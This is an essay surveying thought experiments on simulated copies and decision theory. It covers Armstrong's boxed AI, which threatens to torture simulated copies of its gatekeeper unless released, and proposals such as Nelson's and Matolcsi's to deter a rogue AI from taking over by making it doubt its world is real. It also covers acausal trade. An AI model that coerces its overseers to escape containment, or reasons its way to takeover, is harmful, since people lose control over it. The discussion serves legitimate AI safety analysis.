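Weatherson also shows that the indifference principle gives conflicting answers when there are infinitely many duplicates. In his example, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg in invisible ink. He also makes them immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes the number of wipes so far on the right leg. If Morgan supposes that her left number is 57, only 58 possible right numbers are 57 or less, while infinitely many are greater, so indifference makes her certain that the right number is larger. If she instead supposes that her right number is 68, the same reasoning makes her certain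 that the left number is at least as large. Her answer therefore depends on which leg she considers first. Weatherson grants that this objection is not decisive, since a defender of indifference can reject the rule of probability that would make these results contradictory.

These objections weaken the case for Elga's precise odds more than they weaken Evil's reason to be afraid. If Evil's range is 0.2 to 0.8, he still faces at least a one-in-five chance of torture and will probably want to surrender. If the range runs from 0 to 1, it gives him no guidance, but he still has no reason to think he is safe.

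### The AI in the box

In Stuart Armstrong's *The AI in a Box Boxes You*, published on LessWrong in February 2010, an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal fails to persuade a man called Dave to release it. As he is about to leave, it tells him that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him, put them in the situation he was in five minutes ago, and reproduce his experiences since then. Any copy that also refuses will be tortured for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

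BetaNews' *AI to humanity* (2015) attributes the scenario to Yudkowsky, but the threat to copies came from Armstrong. Yudkowsky had made a related claim, that a superhuman AI could talk its way out of any box. He tested this by playing the AI in two-hour text conversations, and at least two sceptics let him out.

The calculation is simplest if the AI has already made the copies. With N copies, a listener who applies the principle of indifference has a 1/(N+1) chance of being the original, or about one in a million for a million copies. Since the copies are exact, suppose that they and the original all give the same answer. Let T be how bad the torture is for one person, D how bad the AI's escape would be for the original personally, and W how bad it would be for the whole world outside.

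| What the listener cares about | Cost of refusing | Cost of releasing | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only himself | T × N/(N+1) | D/(N+1) | Release it, unless D is more than N times T |
| Himself and the world outside | T × N/(N+1) | W | Refuse, if W is greater than T |
| The world outside and every copy | T × N | W | Depends on N |

With a million copies, a selfish listener should release the AI unless its escape would be over a million times worse for him than a thousand years of torture. For a listener who also cares about the outside world, the question is roughly, as one commenter put it, whether he would accept torture to save everyone else. Adding more copies barely changes this, except in the last row, where the listener also has the first fear and counts the suffering of every copy.

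The second row applies if the listener treats his answer as the original's answer too. Suppose he instead thinks his own answer has only a one in N+1 chance of opening the box. The expected loss from releasing the AI then falls to W/(N+1), and with enough copies he will release it however much he cares about the world. But the original reasons the same way, so the AI gets out.

Armstrong's AI says it will make the copies after a refusal. One commenter concluded that no copies existed yet, so he could not be one. This is a mistake, because every copy would hear the same sentence and draw the same conclusion. But the timing does change the selfish listener's calculation. If he releases the AI, it never makes the copies, so he must be the original and bears all of D, the harm its escape would do to him. He should then release it only if that harm would be less bad for him than the torture.

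### What the commenters would do

Most commenters wanted to keep the AI in the box, and many would have switched it off or smashed it. If Dave is the original, doing either would end the AI and any copies still running. Wei Dai pointed out that this might be too late, since the AI could have predicted Dave's answer and finished the torture before he gave it. To fit a thousand years of torture into one minute, the AI would have to run each of several million copies more than 500 million times faster than a living brain, so some commenters doubted that a computer small enough to fit in a box could do it.

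Others argued that a simulated Dave cannot open anything, so his answer does not matter and he may as well answer as if he were outside. This is good advice for someone who cares mainly about the outside world, but it does not help a selfish listener, because a copy's answer still determines whether the AI tortures that copy.

Yudkowsky answered that he would always press the reset button, and that any AI able to simulate him would know this and see no point in making the threat or carrying it out. This is an example of the general argument for refusing threats. One commenter replied that the AI could simulate people very like Yudkowsky who do not press the button. The commenter admitted that this would give Yudkowsky little reason to think he was one of them, though it would still be a reason to worry about what happened to them.

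Several people also suspected a bluff, since torturing the copies after Dave has refused would gain the AI nothing and use up computing time, and the AI cannot prove to him that the copies exist. Armstrong had anticipated some of these objections and asked readers to also consider an AI they knew from its design to be trustworthy. One commenter said he would release the AI if it could physically torture him for one minute and delete it if it could not. But an AI that wants to keep the original in doubt has a good reason to refuse this test even to its copies, so a refusal would be weak evidence that he was the original.

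Another commenter proposed something close to Elga's brain race. He would commit to building a superintelligence later and having it spend much of a galaxy's resources on simulating people in exactly his present situation. Simulated people who refused to release the AI would get a surprise party and then a blissful life. Since these simulations would far outnumber those run by the boxed AI, anyone who refused could expect the party. But the commitment helps only if he eventually builds the superintelligence, and he said it also required the boxed AI to have limited computing power.

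### Rebuilding a mind from what it typed

A more basic objection is that the AI has no way of making the copies, because it has seen only what Dave typed. In Armstrong's story, they have talked for 23 seconds. One commenter compared extrapolating a person from small talk to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes.

Someone who types 60 words a minute for two hours produces about 43,000 characters, or about 350,000 bits. Moravec's estimate for a human brain was 10¹⁵ bits, nearly three billion times as many. The AI would not need to learn all of these from Dave, because it could fill in much of what people have in common from general knowledge. But it would still have to recover what distinguishes Dave from everyone else, including memories he has never mentioned. More intelligence would help it draw better inferences from the text, but not where the same text fits many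 different people.

An AI working from emails and forum posts would have far less to go on than one working from preserved brain tissue, and even the tissue might not be enough to recreate a person's mind. One writer on the Everything list, a mailing list about theories of many universes, called it "hopelessly naive" to think that anyone could emulate a mind from frozen brain tissue, and compared this to recreating a telephone conversation from a diagram. Others on these lists disagreed, and nobody has settled how much of a mind survives in preserved tissue.

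A commenter who thought the AI could not make such an inference from inside the box suggested that it might do so after taking over the world. The threat would then be about future copies, and the AI would have more computing power and more records. But it still could not recover details that left no trace.

The AI could also invent people and their memories instead of copying anyone outside. Another commenter noticed that an invented Dave would not know his past was false, so he too might reason that nobody could have copied him. This possibility makes it harder to be certain that one is outside, but Elga's argument does not cover it. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil's opponents can duplicate him but cannot make up memories, so the reader of the letter can trust his memories of Dr. Evil's life and doubt only that he is the man who lived it. If the memories may be invented, Dave also has no reason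 to trust what he knows about AI laboratories or boxes. His doubt is then closer to the worry that one is a brain in a vat, which Elga thinks we may consider very unlikely.

### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

One commenter tried to make the threat work without the AI copying Dave. In this version, the AI tells Dave that if he refuses, it will simulate several million thinking beings in similar conversations and torture them whatever they answer. The beings need not resemble Dave and could, for example, be Ewoks.

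The commenter uses evidential decision theory to argue that the threat still has force, even though a simulated person can gain nothing by giving in. Under this theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about your situation. If you refuse, the person outside has also refused, either because you are that person or because you are a simulation that would not otherwise exist. There are then millions of simulated people, and you are almost certainly one of them. If you release the AI, you may still be the person outside, and nobody may ever have run the simulations. Releasing it is therefore better news. Greene's Margaret is in a similar position when she decides whether to start her simulations.

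Someone who considers only what an act causes will be unmoved, because their answer does not change who they are. Elga's principle does not support the argument either, because it covers people in indistinguishable states, and a human who can see his own hands is not in the same state as an Ewok. If the AI gives up on resemblance to avoid the problem of copying, the listener must accept a much stronger principle, on which he might be anyone who faces a roughly similar choice. The argument also compares a world with one such person to a world with millions, but Elga's principle covers only people in the same world.

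### Simulation capture

Scott Alexander reused Armstrong's case in a 2018 April Fools' Day post, calling it "simulation capture" and putting the copying in the past. When the listener says that he does not care about copies of himself, the AI replies that it made a million of them five minutes ago and asks how likely he is to be the real one.

Alexander also suggested a more metaphysical reading, which returns to the pattern view. Perhaps there cannot be two copies of the same consciousness, only one consciousness running in two places. When the AI creates a million exact copies, you would be spread over your own brain and all the simulations. When it changes the simulations slightly, your consciousness divides, and 99.9999 per cent of you is inside the machine. On this reading, the AI has captured you, and your uncertainty about who you are matters much less.

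He used the idea to imagine rescues as well as threats. In his post, a benevolent superintelligence in another universe runs a thousand copies of a person who is about to die here, so that most of that person continues in the simulation. He presented this as speculation for the holiday and wrote that nobody really knows how consciousness works or what it means to have two copies of a consciousness.

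Some of his readers objected to the metaphysics. One asked whether you would instantly become half as conscious on Earth if someone built a perfect replica of you on the moon. If so, and if anyone could detect the change, it would carry a signal faster than light. Another wrote that you could punch a billion copies of him in the face a billion times and he would never have a bloody lip. This is a fair reply to the claim that the copies are him, but he can be sure of avoiding the bloody lip only if he already knows that he is not one of the copies.

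## Making an AI doubt that its world is real

In Armstrong's story, an AI makes a man doubt that he is outside the computer. In a 2007 message to SL4, Rolf Nelson had already proposed giving an AI the same kind of doubt.

Nelson reduced the future to two scenarios. In the first, people build a Friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the second, someone accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole Internet and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson asked what a person in 2007 could do to deter this AI, assuming that nothing they did could make the first scenario more likely.

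His answer was to promise, loudly and publicly, that if the first scenario happened, he would ask the Friendly AI in about 2050 to build a copy of the rogue AI from the second scenario, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. He would run the copy until it thought it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it went ahead, he would shut it down before it finished C. If it rewrote itself to be Friendly and found a harmless way to do the calculation, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read this promise and could not be sure it wasn't the copy.

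### When sparing humanity pays

Suppose the AI would give up a fraction s of what it could otherwise gain by sparing humanity, and that it assigns probability p to being a test copy. If complete success is worth 1, the outcomes are as follows.

| What the AI does | If it is the real AI | If it is a test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys humanity | 1 | 0 |
| Spares humanity | 1 − s | 1 − s |

Destroying humanity has an expected value of 1 − p, and sparing it is worth 1 − s in either case, so sparing it is better whenever p is greater than s. If leaving the Earth alone means giving up a millionth of what the AI could gain, the AI should leave it alone once it thinks the chance of a test is more than one in a million. If Nelson had demanded half of everything, the AI would have to think a test more likely than not before complying.

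This calculation assumes that the AI believes the promise, cannot tell a test from reality, and compares gambles by expected value. Above all, it assumes that the AI values success inside a simulation as highly as success outside. Nelson chose a goal that makes this plausible, because a computer that works out C inside a simulation has really worked out C. Most goals lack this property. When LessWrong users discussed the proposal in 2010, one pointed out that a paperclip maximizer might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. It would reason that if it is real, it should destroy humanity, and if it is simulated, nothing it does will affect the number of paperclips. It would therefore make the same choice however likely a test was.

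Nelson did not explain how the AI should arrive at p. The two scenarios are alternatives, so the real AI and its copy never exist in the same world, and Elga's indifference principle does not cover them. The AI might use the probability that humanity would have built a Friendly AI and kept the promise. If that is one in a thousand, p is about one in a thousand, and the promise works as long as s is smaller. If the AI also gives more weight to worlds that contain more AIs in its position, people could raise p by running more copies. With a million copies, the same one-in-a-thousand chance would raise p to about 0.999. People also disagree about how to compare worlds of different sizes when they discuss Bostrom's argument.

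The LessWrong user who raised the paperclip problem also objected that nobody could simulate every possible rogue AI, since there are too many things such an AI might want to calculate. One reply was that simulating a random sample would be enough if it made every such AI suspect that it was in the sample. But the more possible goals there are, the smaller the chance that the sample includes any particular one. If the AI cares about being that exact copy, its credence that it is in the sample could still fall below s.

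### Nelson's list of failures

In December 2007, Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, listed six ways in which an AI might turn out to be "deterrence-proof":

- It destroys the world before it gets round to considering that it might be in a simulation.
- Its way of reasoning departs from ideal probability theory and wrongly rules the idea out.
- Its programmers, who believe that their own world is real, build that belief in as an axiom.
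- It evolved, and acting as though it was not in a simulation helped its ancestors.
- It responds by making many simulated copies of itself.
- Its goals refer only to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it.

Nelson considered the first four irrational, because AIs in this position would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility seriously. This may be true, but an AI could still be irrational and kill people.

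Michael Vassar, who later ran the Singularity Institute, added in the comments that the AI might know of another kind of simulation it was more likely to be in, and that people might be unable to commit themselves to running the tests. Another correspondent suggested that the AI could use more and more computing power to see whether its world ran out of it. Nelson thought the plan would probably fail, but that it might still be worth trying with so much at stake.

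His revised list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012), gives more attention to the people running the tests. They might find the tests too expensive or worry that the simulated AI would escape. By then they might also have ethical rules against creating intelligent beings for such a purpose. They might also lose interest, since they have to keep the promise only if humanity is already safe.

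Losing interest would be an even bigger problem for Nelson's second promise, which he called the Open Promise. He promised to ask an AI, after the Singularity, which promise people should have made beforehand, and then to act as though they had made it. Nobody would have to spend more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources on it, and he hoped it would raise humanity's prospects by at least the same proportion, for example by cutting the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to less than 49.9995 per cent. But Nelson admitted that people who had endorsed a vague policy might later carry it out in whatever way was most convenient, and achieve nothing.

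He also noted that humans never change what they do after hearing simulation arguments, and wondered whether other powerful minds would be the same. By then he had come across Elga's Dr. Evil thought experiment, and he guessed that Elga himself would not surrender in Dr. Evil's position.

### An AI that refuses to understand

In May 2010, a LessWrong user raised a cleverer objection. Before looking at the outside world, a rogue AI could modify itself to be unable to understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would see this and realize that threatening it was pointless.

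This works only if the simulators then give up. One reply was that they might intend to run the test and then shut it down anyway, in which case an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to leave its understanding intact. Another user calculated when the AI should blind itself. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of completing its calculation if it takes over the Earth and a 98 per cent chance if it doesn't. If it blinds itself, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time when it is real and never when it is in a test. It should therefore blind itself only if it is more than 98/99 (about 98.99 per cent) sure that it is real. This is the same threshold as before, with s equal to 1/99.

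The reply seems right about the simulators' selfish motives. Nelson's simulators already live in a safe world, so they gain nothing from any of the tests, and they have no new selfish reason to stop when they discover that one AI has blinded itself. They might still prefer to use their resources on AIs that could respond.

### From a threat to an exchange

Other participants in the SL4 thread had meanwhile turned the proposal into an exchange between the Friendly AI and the rogue AI. The Friendly AI does something for the rogue AI's goal in the world where the Friendly AI wins, and in return the rogue AI spares humanity in the world where the rogue AI wins. Each AI simulates the other and does its part because it predicts that the other will too. This is an early example of acausal trade, in which the two sides never communicate.

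An exchange avoids one problem on Nelson's 2012 list, an AI that ignores coercion as a policy. It also gives the Friendly AI a reason to keep its side of the deal, if it cares about people in the world where it lost. But one LessWrong commenter thought the winners would have far too many possible rogue AIs to satisfy. She wrote that it would be ironic if humanity survived and then spent all its resources simulating disasters that had not happened.

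The idea of using simulations to influence an AI reappeared briefly in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) made it part of a much longer appeal. Turchin addresses the AI directly, on the theory that any AI trying to improve itself will read what people have written about AI. He gives it some 40 arguments for keeping humans alive. Some are practical, such as the usefulness of human workers, and others try to persuade it that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence. He asks it to spend a millionth of its resources on acting benevolently. If the AI had a whole galaxy, that share would give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars.

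Turchin recognizes that many of his arguments resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. An AI could ignore all such wagers, or set one against another, since there may also be a small chance that killing humans would benefit it. He answers that the chance of being in a simulation is not small, and that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait if waiting is safe, but humans might switch the AI off or build a rival in the meantime.

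Turchin estimates that publishing the text improves humanity's chances of survival by about 1 per cent, but there is no obvious way to check this.

### Soares against the bargain

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that none of this gives people a reason to expect an unfriendly AI to leave them anything. A paperclip maximizer cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips, and he thought schemes like Nelson's would not get it more.

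He first considered people who promise to reward the AI later if it hands over half of the reachable universe now. The AI should refuse, because then it keeps everything. If it agrees and the people later give back, say, 1 per cent of the universe from their half, it ends up with only 51 per cent.

People could instead threaten to make many copies of the AI and give them bad experiences if it refuses. Soares expected a superintelligence to ignore threats as a policy, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for always pressing the reset button on Armstrong's boxed AI. Anyone who accepts that reason should expect the same policy to protect a rogue AI from threats.

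Soares also doubted that a powerful AI would stay uncertain about whether its world was real. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run, and an AI could look for signs that are hard to fake, such as how a real stock market reacts to superhumanly good trades. Even if the AI did suspect a simulation, he saw no particular reason for it to expect the simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for something arbitrary such as making corkscrews.

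### Ten planets for one

The most detailed reply came from David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He agreed with Soares about the half-universe bargain and about threats, but proposed a bargain in which humanity would give up less. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, it should use a little of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. Some of these societies will lose control of their AI. If that AI leaves the humans alive and free on their planet, the simulators will reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it will get no planets and, at best, a server to run on.

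A paperclip maximizer can make real paperclips on these planets, so the argument no longer requires it to value simulated ones. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If p is the probability it assigns to being simulated, sparing humanity is the better choice when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). If the simulators offered a thousand planets, a probability of 0.1 per cent would be enough.

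The AI must also commit to never harming the humans, and must do so before it is smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, though it may conquer the rest of the universe afterwards. This partly answers Soares's point that reality is hard to fake, because the AI will already have made the commitment by the time it is sure. It still has to be uncertain at the start, but Matolcsi thinks a civilization with the resources of many galaxies could fool an AI that has only just become able to take over one planet. As for what the simulators want, he argues that the people most likely to simulate this moment in Earth's history are the descendants of those who lived through it.

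In 2025 Turchin, under his username avturchin, and James Miller suggested that the simulator might instead be a paperclip maximizer studying what other species build. An AI that found this more plausible would have no reason to think that kindness to humans would benefit it. Matolcsi lists this kind of confusion among the ways his plan could fail, though he considers it unlikely.

He also worries that the AI might lose much more than a planet by sparing people. If doing so delayed its expansion by a year, whole galaxies would pass out of reach. He estimates the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, and thinks enough people would be willing to compensate the AI for it. He does not claim the plan would make a takeover safe, because an AI in a hurry might still use weapons of mass destruction to seize power, even if it wanted to limit deaths.

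The simulations raise a moral problem because the AI might kill real people in them. Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulations with actors or unconscious imitations of people. If that proved impossible, he would give the victims an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed.

### Would anyone pay?

Commenters first raised the difficulty about keeping promises that Nelson had raised earlier. Wei Dai, replying under Matolcsi's post, denied that anyone today can bind people who live after the Singularity. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, and said the adult will ignore it. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour such a vow if it cost him a hundred-millionth of his fortune.

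It is not obvious that he would. As Wei Dai noted, someone who wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible can always use another planet, so giving up even a tiny fraction of vast resources is a real loss. But the plan only needs enough people who feel as Matolcsi does to contribute. A rogue AI that saw an even chance of enough people contributing would halve its estimate of p, and a larger reward could compensate for that.

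Lucius Bushnaq objected that the AI could run simulations too, as Nelson had feared in 2007. Suppose humanity wins in one world out of a thousand and runs a million tests there, an average of a thousand tests per world. A victorious AI could run about 100,000 simulations of its younger self in each of the other worlds and let them do as they liked. A young AI could then be about 99 per cent sure that it was not in one of the humans' tests. At ten planets per test, sparing anyone would no longer be worthwhile.

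Matolcsi replied that simulations take few resources to run and that the contest is over who offers the larger reward. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will not give away many planets to outbid people who are trying to save the Earth. In Bushnaq's example, the humans could restore the incentive by offering a little over 99 planets instead of ten.

This exchange suggests that the number of simulations matters less than it first appears. Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, both thought that it hardly matters to an AI that cares about the outside world, because such an AI would compare the total payment with the total cost. A million tests that pay ten planets each are worth no more to it than a single test that pays ten million planets. Matolcsi accepted this for an ideally rational AI, but wanted to run many tests in case the first AI to take over reasoned more like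 a person. The proposal then becomes a trade in which people in worlds that succeed pay AIs to spare people in worlds that fail.

Soares's main objection to the trade was that too few worlds might succeed. He was thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history constantly splits into branches. Someone can give humanity a 50 per cent chance without believing that it survives in half of the branches, because the outcome may already be almost fixed and we may just not know which way. If survival would take 75 lucky coin tosses at the quantum level, humanity survives in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they could barely buy a single star for the others.

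Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this figure was far too pessimistic. Small quantum events decades ago affected which people were born. If even one of those people has reduced the risk by one part in ten billion, chance makes a far bigger difference than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares largely agreed about branches that had separated decades ago, but thought his figure was more plausible for those that had separated only in the last few years.

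The trade could still fail at much better odds than his. If one branch in a billion survives and each AI has to give up a hundred-millionth of its universe to spare humanity, the survivors would have to give ten times everything they own in return. If each AI has to give up only one planet, the survivors would have to give about a billion planets, which a civilization spanning many galaxies could easily hand over. Whether the survivors can keep their side of the trade therefore depends heavily on whether sparing people would slow the AI down.

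Soares had also argued that the survivors would waste most of their payments on AIs that never existed, because they could not tell which AIs had won elsewhere. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet and they discussed the terms in private. Matolcsi had convinced him that, instead of guessing, the survivors could watch for real alien species about to release a rogue AI and make their offer to that AI. Soares still described the resulting hope as "maybe we'll get sold to aliens".

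## Influence without causation

In the trades that grew out of Nelson's proposal, neither side can send the other a message or cause it to do anything. Whether such a deal makes sense depends on whether you should ever choose an act for the sake of something the act cannot cause. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 1969 in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.

### Newcomb's problem

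The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle behind this dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers. In Yudkowsky's version (*Timeless Decision Theory*, 2010), a superintelligence called the Predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B.

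The Predictor has already guessed what you will do. If it expected you to take only box B, it put the million inside, and if it expected you to take both, it left box B empty. It has since moved on to another game, so the contents can no longer change. You have watched a thousand people play, and it predicted every choice correctly.

Suppose the Predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. One way to compare the choices is to ask how much money you should expect to have, given that you made each one:

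- Only box B: 1,000,000 × p
- Both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

Taking only box B has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p, the probability that the Predictor is right, is above 0.5005. If the Predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking only box B and $101,000 for taking both boxes. A person who guessed your choices very slightly better than a coin toss would therefore be accurate enough, so the Predictor does not need to be a superintelligence.

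### Why take both boxes?

A causal decision theorist will say that these calculations use the wrong probabilities. Let q be your credence that box B is full. The box is already full or empty, and nothing you do now can change that, so you should use the same q for both choices. Taking only box B is then worth $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q, however good the Predictor is.

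In Yudkowsky's version, box B can have an open back that lets a friend look inside, though she cannot signal to you. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she will hope that you take both boxes, because you would get $1,000 more either way. You therefore know what a well-informed person who wanted you to be rich would advise, and it seems strange to do the opposite.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis answers the obvious objection that people who take one box end up rich. He replies that causal theorists never had a choice about whether to have a million, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 but could have had $1,001,000 by taking both, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000 and would have had nothing by taking one. On this view, the difference in winnings reflects what the Predictor put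 in front of people, not how well they chose.

Causal theorists can also point to cases where acting on a correlation is a mistake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die, and among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, so it is the better choice, even though your decision to chew would give a friend reason to worry that you have the gene. To a causal theorist, leaving the $1,000 behind is the same mistake as avoiding gum.

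Yudkowsky thinks the cases differ in whether you would have reason to bind yourself in advance. Everyone agrees that, before the Predictor examines you, you should bind yourself to taking only box B, because this would cause the Predictor to put the million inside. But you would have no reason to bind yourself to avoiding gum, since that would not change your genes. This seems to be a real difference, but it does not show that someone who missed the chance to bind herself should take only box B. A causal theorist can consistently say that she should regret the missed chance and take both boxes.

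Most specialists side with the causal theorists, though the samples are small. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a LessWrong post, reports a survey of 931 philosophers in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes, 21.3 per cent favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. Of the 31 decision theorists among them, 19 favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. Those who favour two boxes do so for different reasons. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the usual premise, that you should always take an option that is better regardless of the state of things you cannot affect, but defend two-boxing with a different argument.

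### Four decision theories

The threshold of 0.5005 comes from evidential decision theory, which one commenter applied to Armstrong's boxed AI. Under this theory, you should take the act that would be the best news to learn you had taken, which means taking one box and avoiding gum. Under causal decision theory, you should take the act that you expect to have the best effects, which means taking both boxes and chewing gum. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which you take one box and still chew gum.

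The philosopher John Leslie (1991) gave an early description of what LessWrong users later called acausal influence. He imagined having an exact double in the other half of the universe. If you throw a stone at a bird, your double throws one too, and Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the other throw. He did not think it was real causation, but he thought it was just as good for getting things done.

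Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) was a more direct influence on LessWrong, where users often recommended it. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Drescher (2009) explained the book's central idea with an example. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and consider whether its state a billion years ago was one that would lead, by the laws of physics, to Drescher's right hand being up today. If he wants the answer to be yes, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it doesn't cause or change anything in the past, but he has as much choice about this fact about the past as he has about his hand.

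Drescher applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and took one box. He would leave the $1,000 even if both boxes were transparent and he could see the million dollars, because if he were someone who took the $1,000, the Predictor would not have put the million there. He admitted that this choice was shockingly counterintuitive, and that he was offering intuitions about test cases without a formal theory.

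Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky had been mentioning a "timeless decision theory" for some time without publishing it, and Dai wrote that there seemed little hope he would publish it soon. One reader complained that people kept using the name as though it referred to something they could look up. Yudkowsky listed the theory's main ideas in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* six days after Dai's post and published a long paper on it in 2010.

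Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats a decision as the output of a computation that can run in more than one place. In Yudkowsky's example, Andy faces the boxes at eight in the morning, and the Predictor has already run a simulation of him. If Andy and the simulation run the same computation, they must reach the same answer, just as two calculators must agree on a sum. Andy should therefore ask what would happen if this computation produced "one box". The simulation would have produced "one box" too, and the million would be there. Yudkowsky argues that the causal theorist imagines an impossible world in which Andy takes one box and an identical computation produces "two boxes". The simulation need not be exact, as long as its answer is likely enough to match Andy's.

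Andy can still chew gum, because no computation about what to chew determines who has the gene.

The 2010 paper describes this procedure in words but doesn't state the theory completely. Yudkowsky postponed the formal algorithm, writing that he first wanted to add further steps and justify them. He also conceded that no experiment can decide between TDT and its rivals, since they disagree only about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

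Dai's proposal, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), differs in how it treats evidence. He asks you to imagine that you are an AI's decision algorithm. Your input is all the AI's memories and observations, and you must return an output. Your output will be the same wherever anyone runs you, or an equivalent program, on that input. You choose the output that gives the best results across all the worlds you cared about at the start, including those your observations seem to rule out.

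Dai uses the counterfactual mugging problem, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March, to show why this matters. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it thinks you would have paid on heads. Suppose you start with $100. If you would pay, you end up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. If you would refuse, you have $100 either way.

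Now the coin has landed heads and the predictor is asking for the money. You know you will never see the $10,000, but a follower of UDT would pay anyway. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of both causal and evidential decision theory would refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

| Theory | What you ask about your options | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
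|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Which act would be the best news? | One box | Refuse |
| Causal | Which act will have the best effects? | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Timeless | Which output of my computation is best, given what I know now? | One box | Refuse, as people usually interpret it |
| Updateless | Which output would have looked best before I learned anything? | One box | Pay |

Dai later changed the theory so that the algorithm chooses a complete policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

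EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is how likely that history is if the algorithm adopts f, and U(E) is how good that history is. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest total and then follows that policy, whatever it observes.

The difficult part is calculating M, which requires determining which other events in the world depend on the algorithm's own output. Dai did not know how the algorithm should do this. He assumed that it had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to do so and called the problem open. He also left open how to translate human preferences into a form the algorithm could use.

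### Trading without contact

The prisoner's dilemma shows how two agents might use this kind of reasoning to help each other. In Drescher's version, two players who cannot communicate each write down "cooperate" or "defect". If both cooperate, they get $99 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each player cares only about their own money.

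In this prisoner's dilemma, you get $99 if the other player cooperates, and $1 more if you defect, whatever the other player does. This is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums, where the other player's choice decides whether there is $99 in the opaque box. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis makes this point about the dilemma in general and describes it as two Newcomb problems side by side. If r is the probability that the other player's choice matches yours, cooperating has the higher conditional expected value when 99r is greater than 1 + 99(1 − r), or when r is above about 0.505.

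If the players are twins who think alike, r may be close to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so. Causal theorists therefore defect even against an exact copy. Drescher would cooperate, because he argues that if both players are competent enough to find the right answer, the other player will reach the same answer he does, much as he can predict someone's answer to an addition by doing the addition himself.

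Acausal trade extends this to agents who want different things. Suppose each of two AIs can do a favour that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises the other's by 10. They cannot communicate, but each understands the other's program well enough to predict what it will do. If each does the favour only because it predicts that the other will too, both gain 9 overall.

This requires each AI to predict the other accurately. Each would do best by receiving the favour and doing nothing in return, so each has a reason to look trustworthy while planning to cheat. Each therefore has to predict what the other will actually do, and can't rely on its stated intentions. A commenter under Dai's post gave an example in which two people each design an AI for a single prisoner's dilemma, with the programs hidden from each other. In this example, designers who would defect themselves should program their AIs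 to defect too, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise cooperative decision theory. Knowing that the other AI generally follows TDT or UDT would then be of little use.

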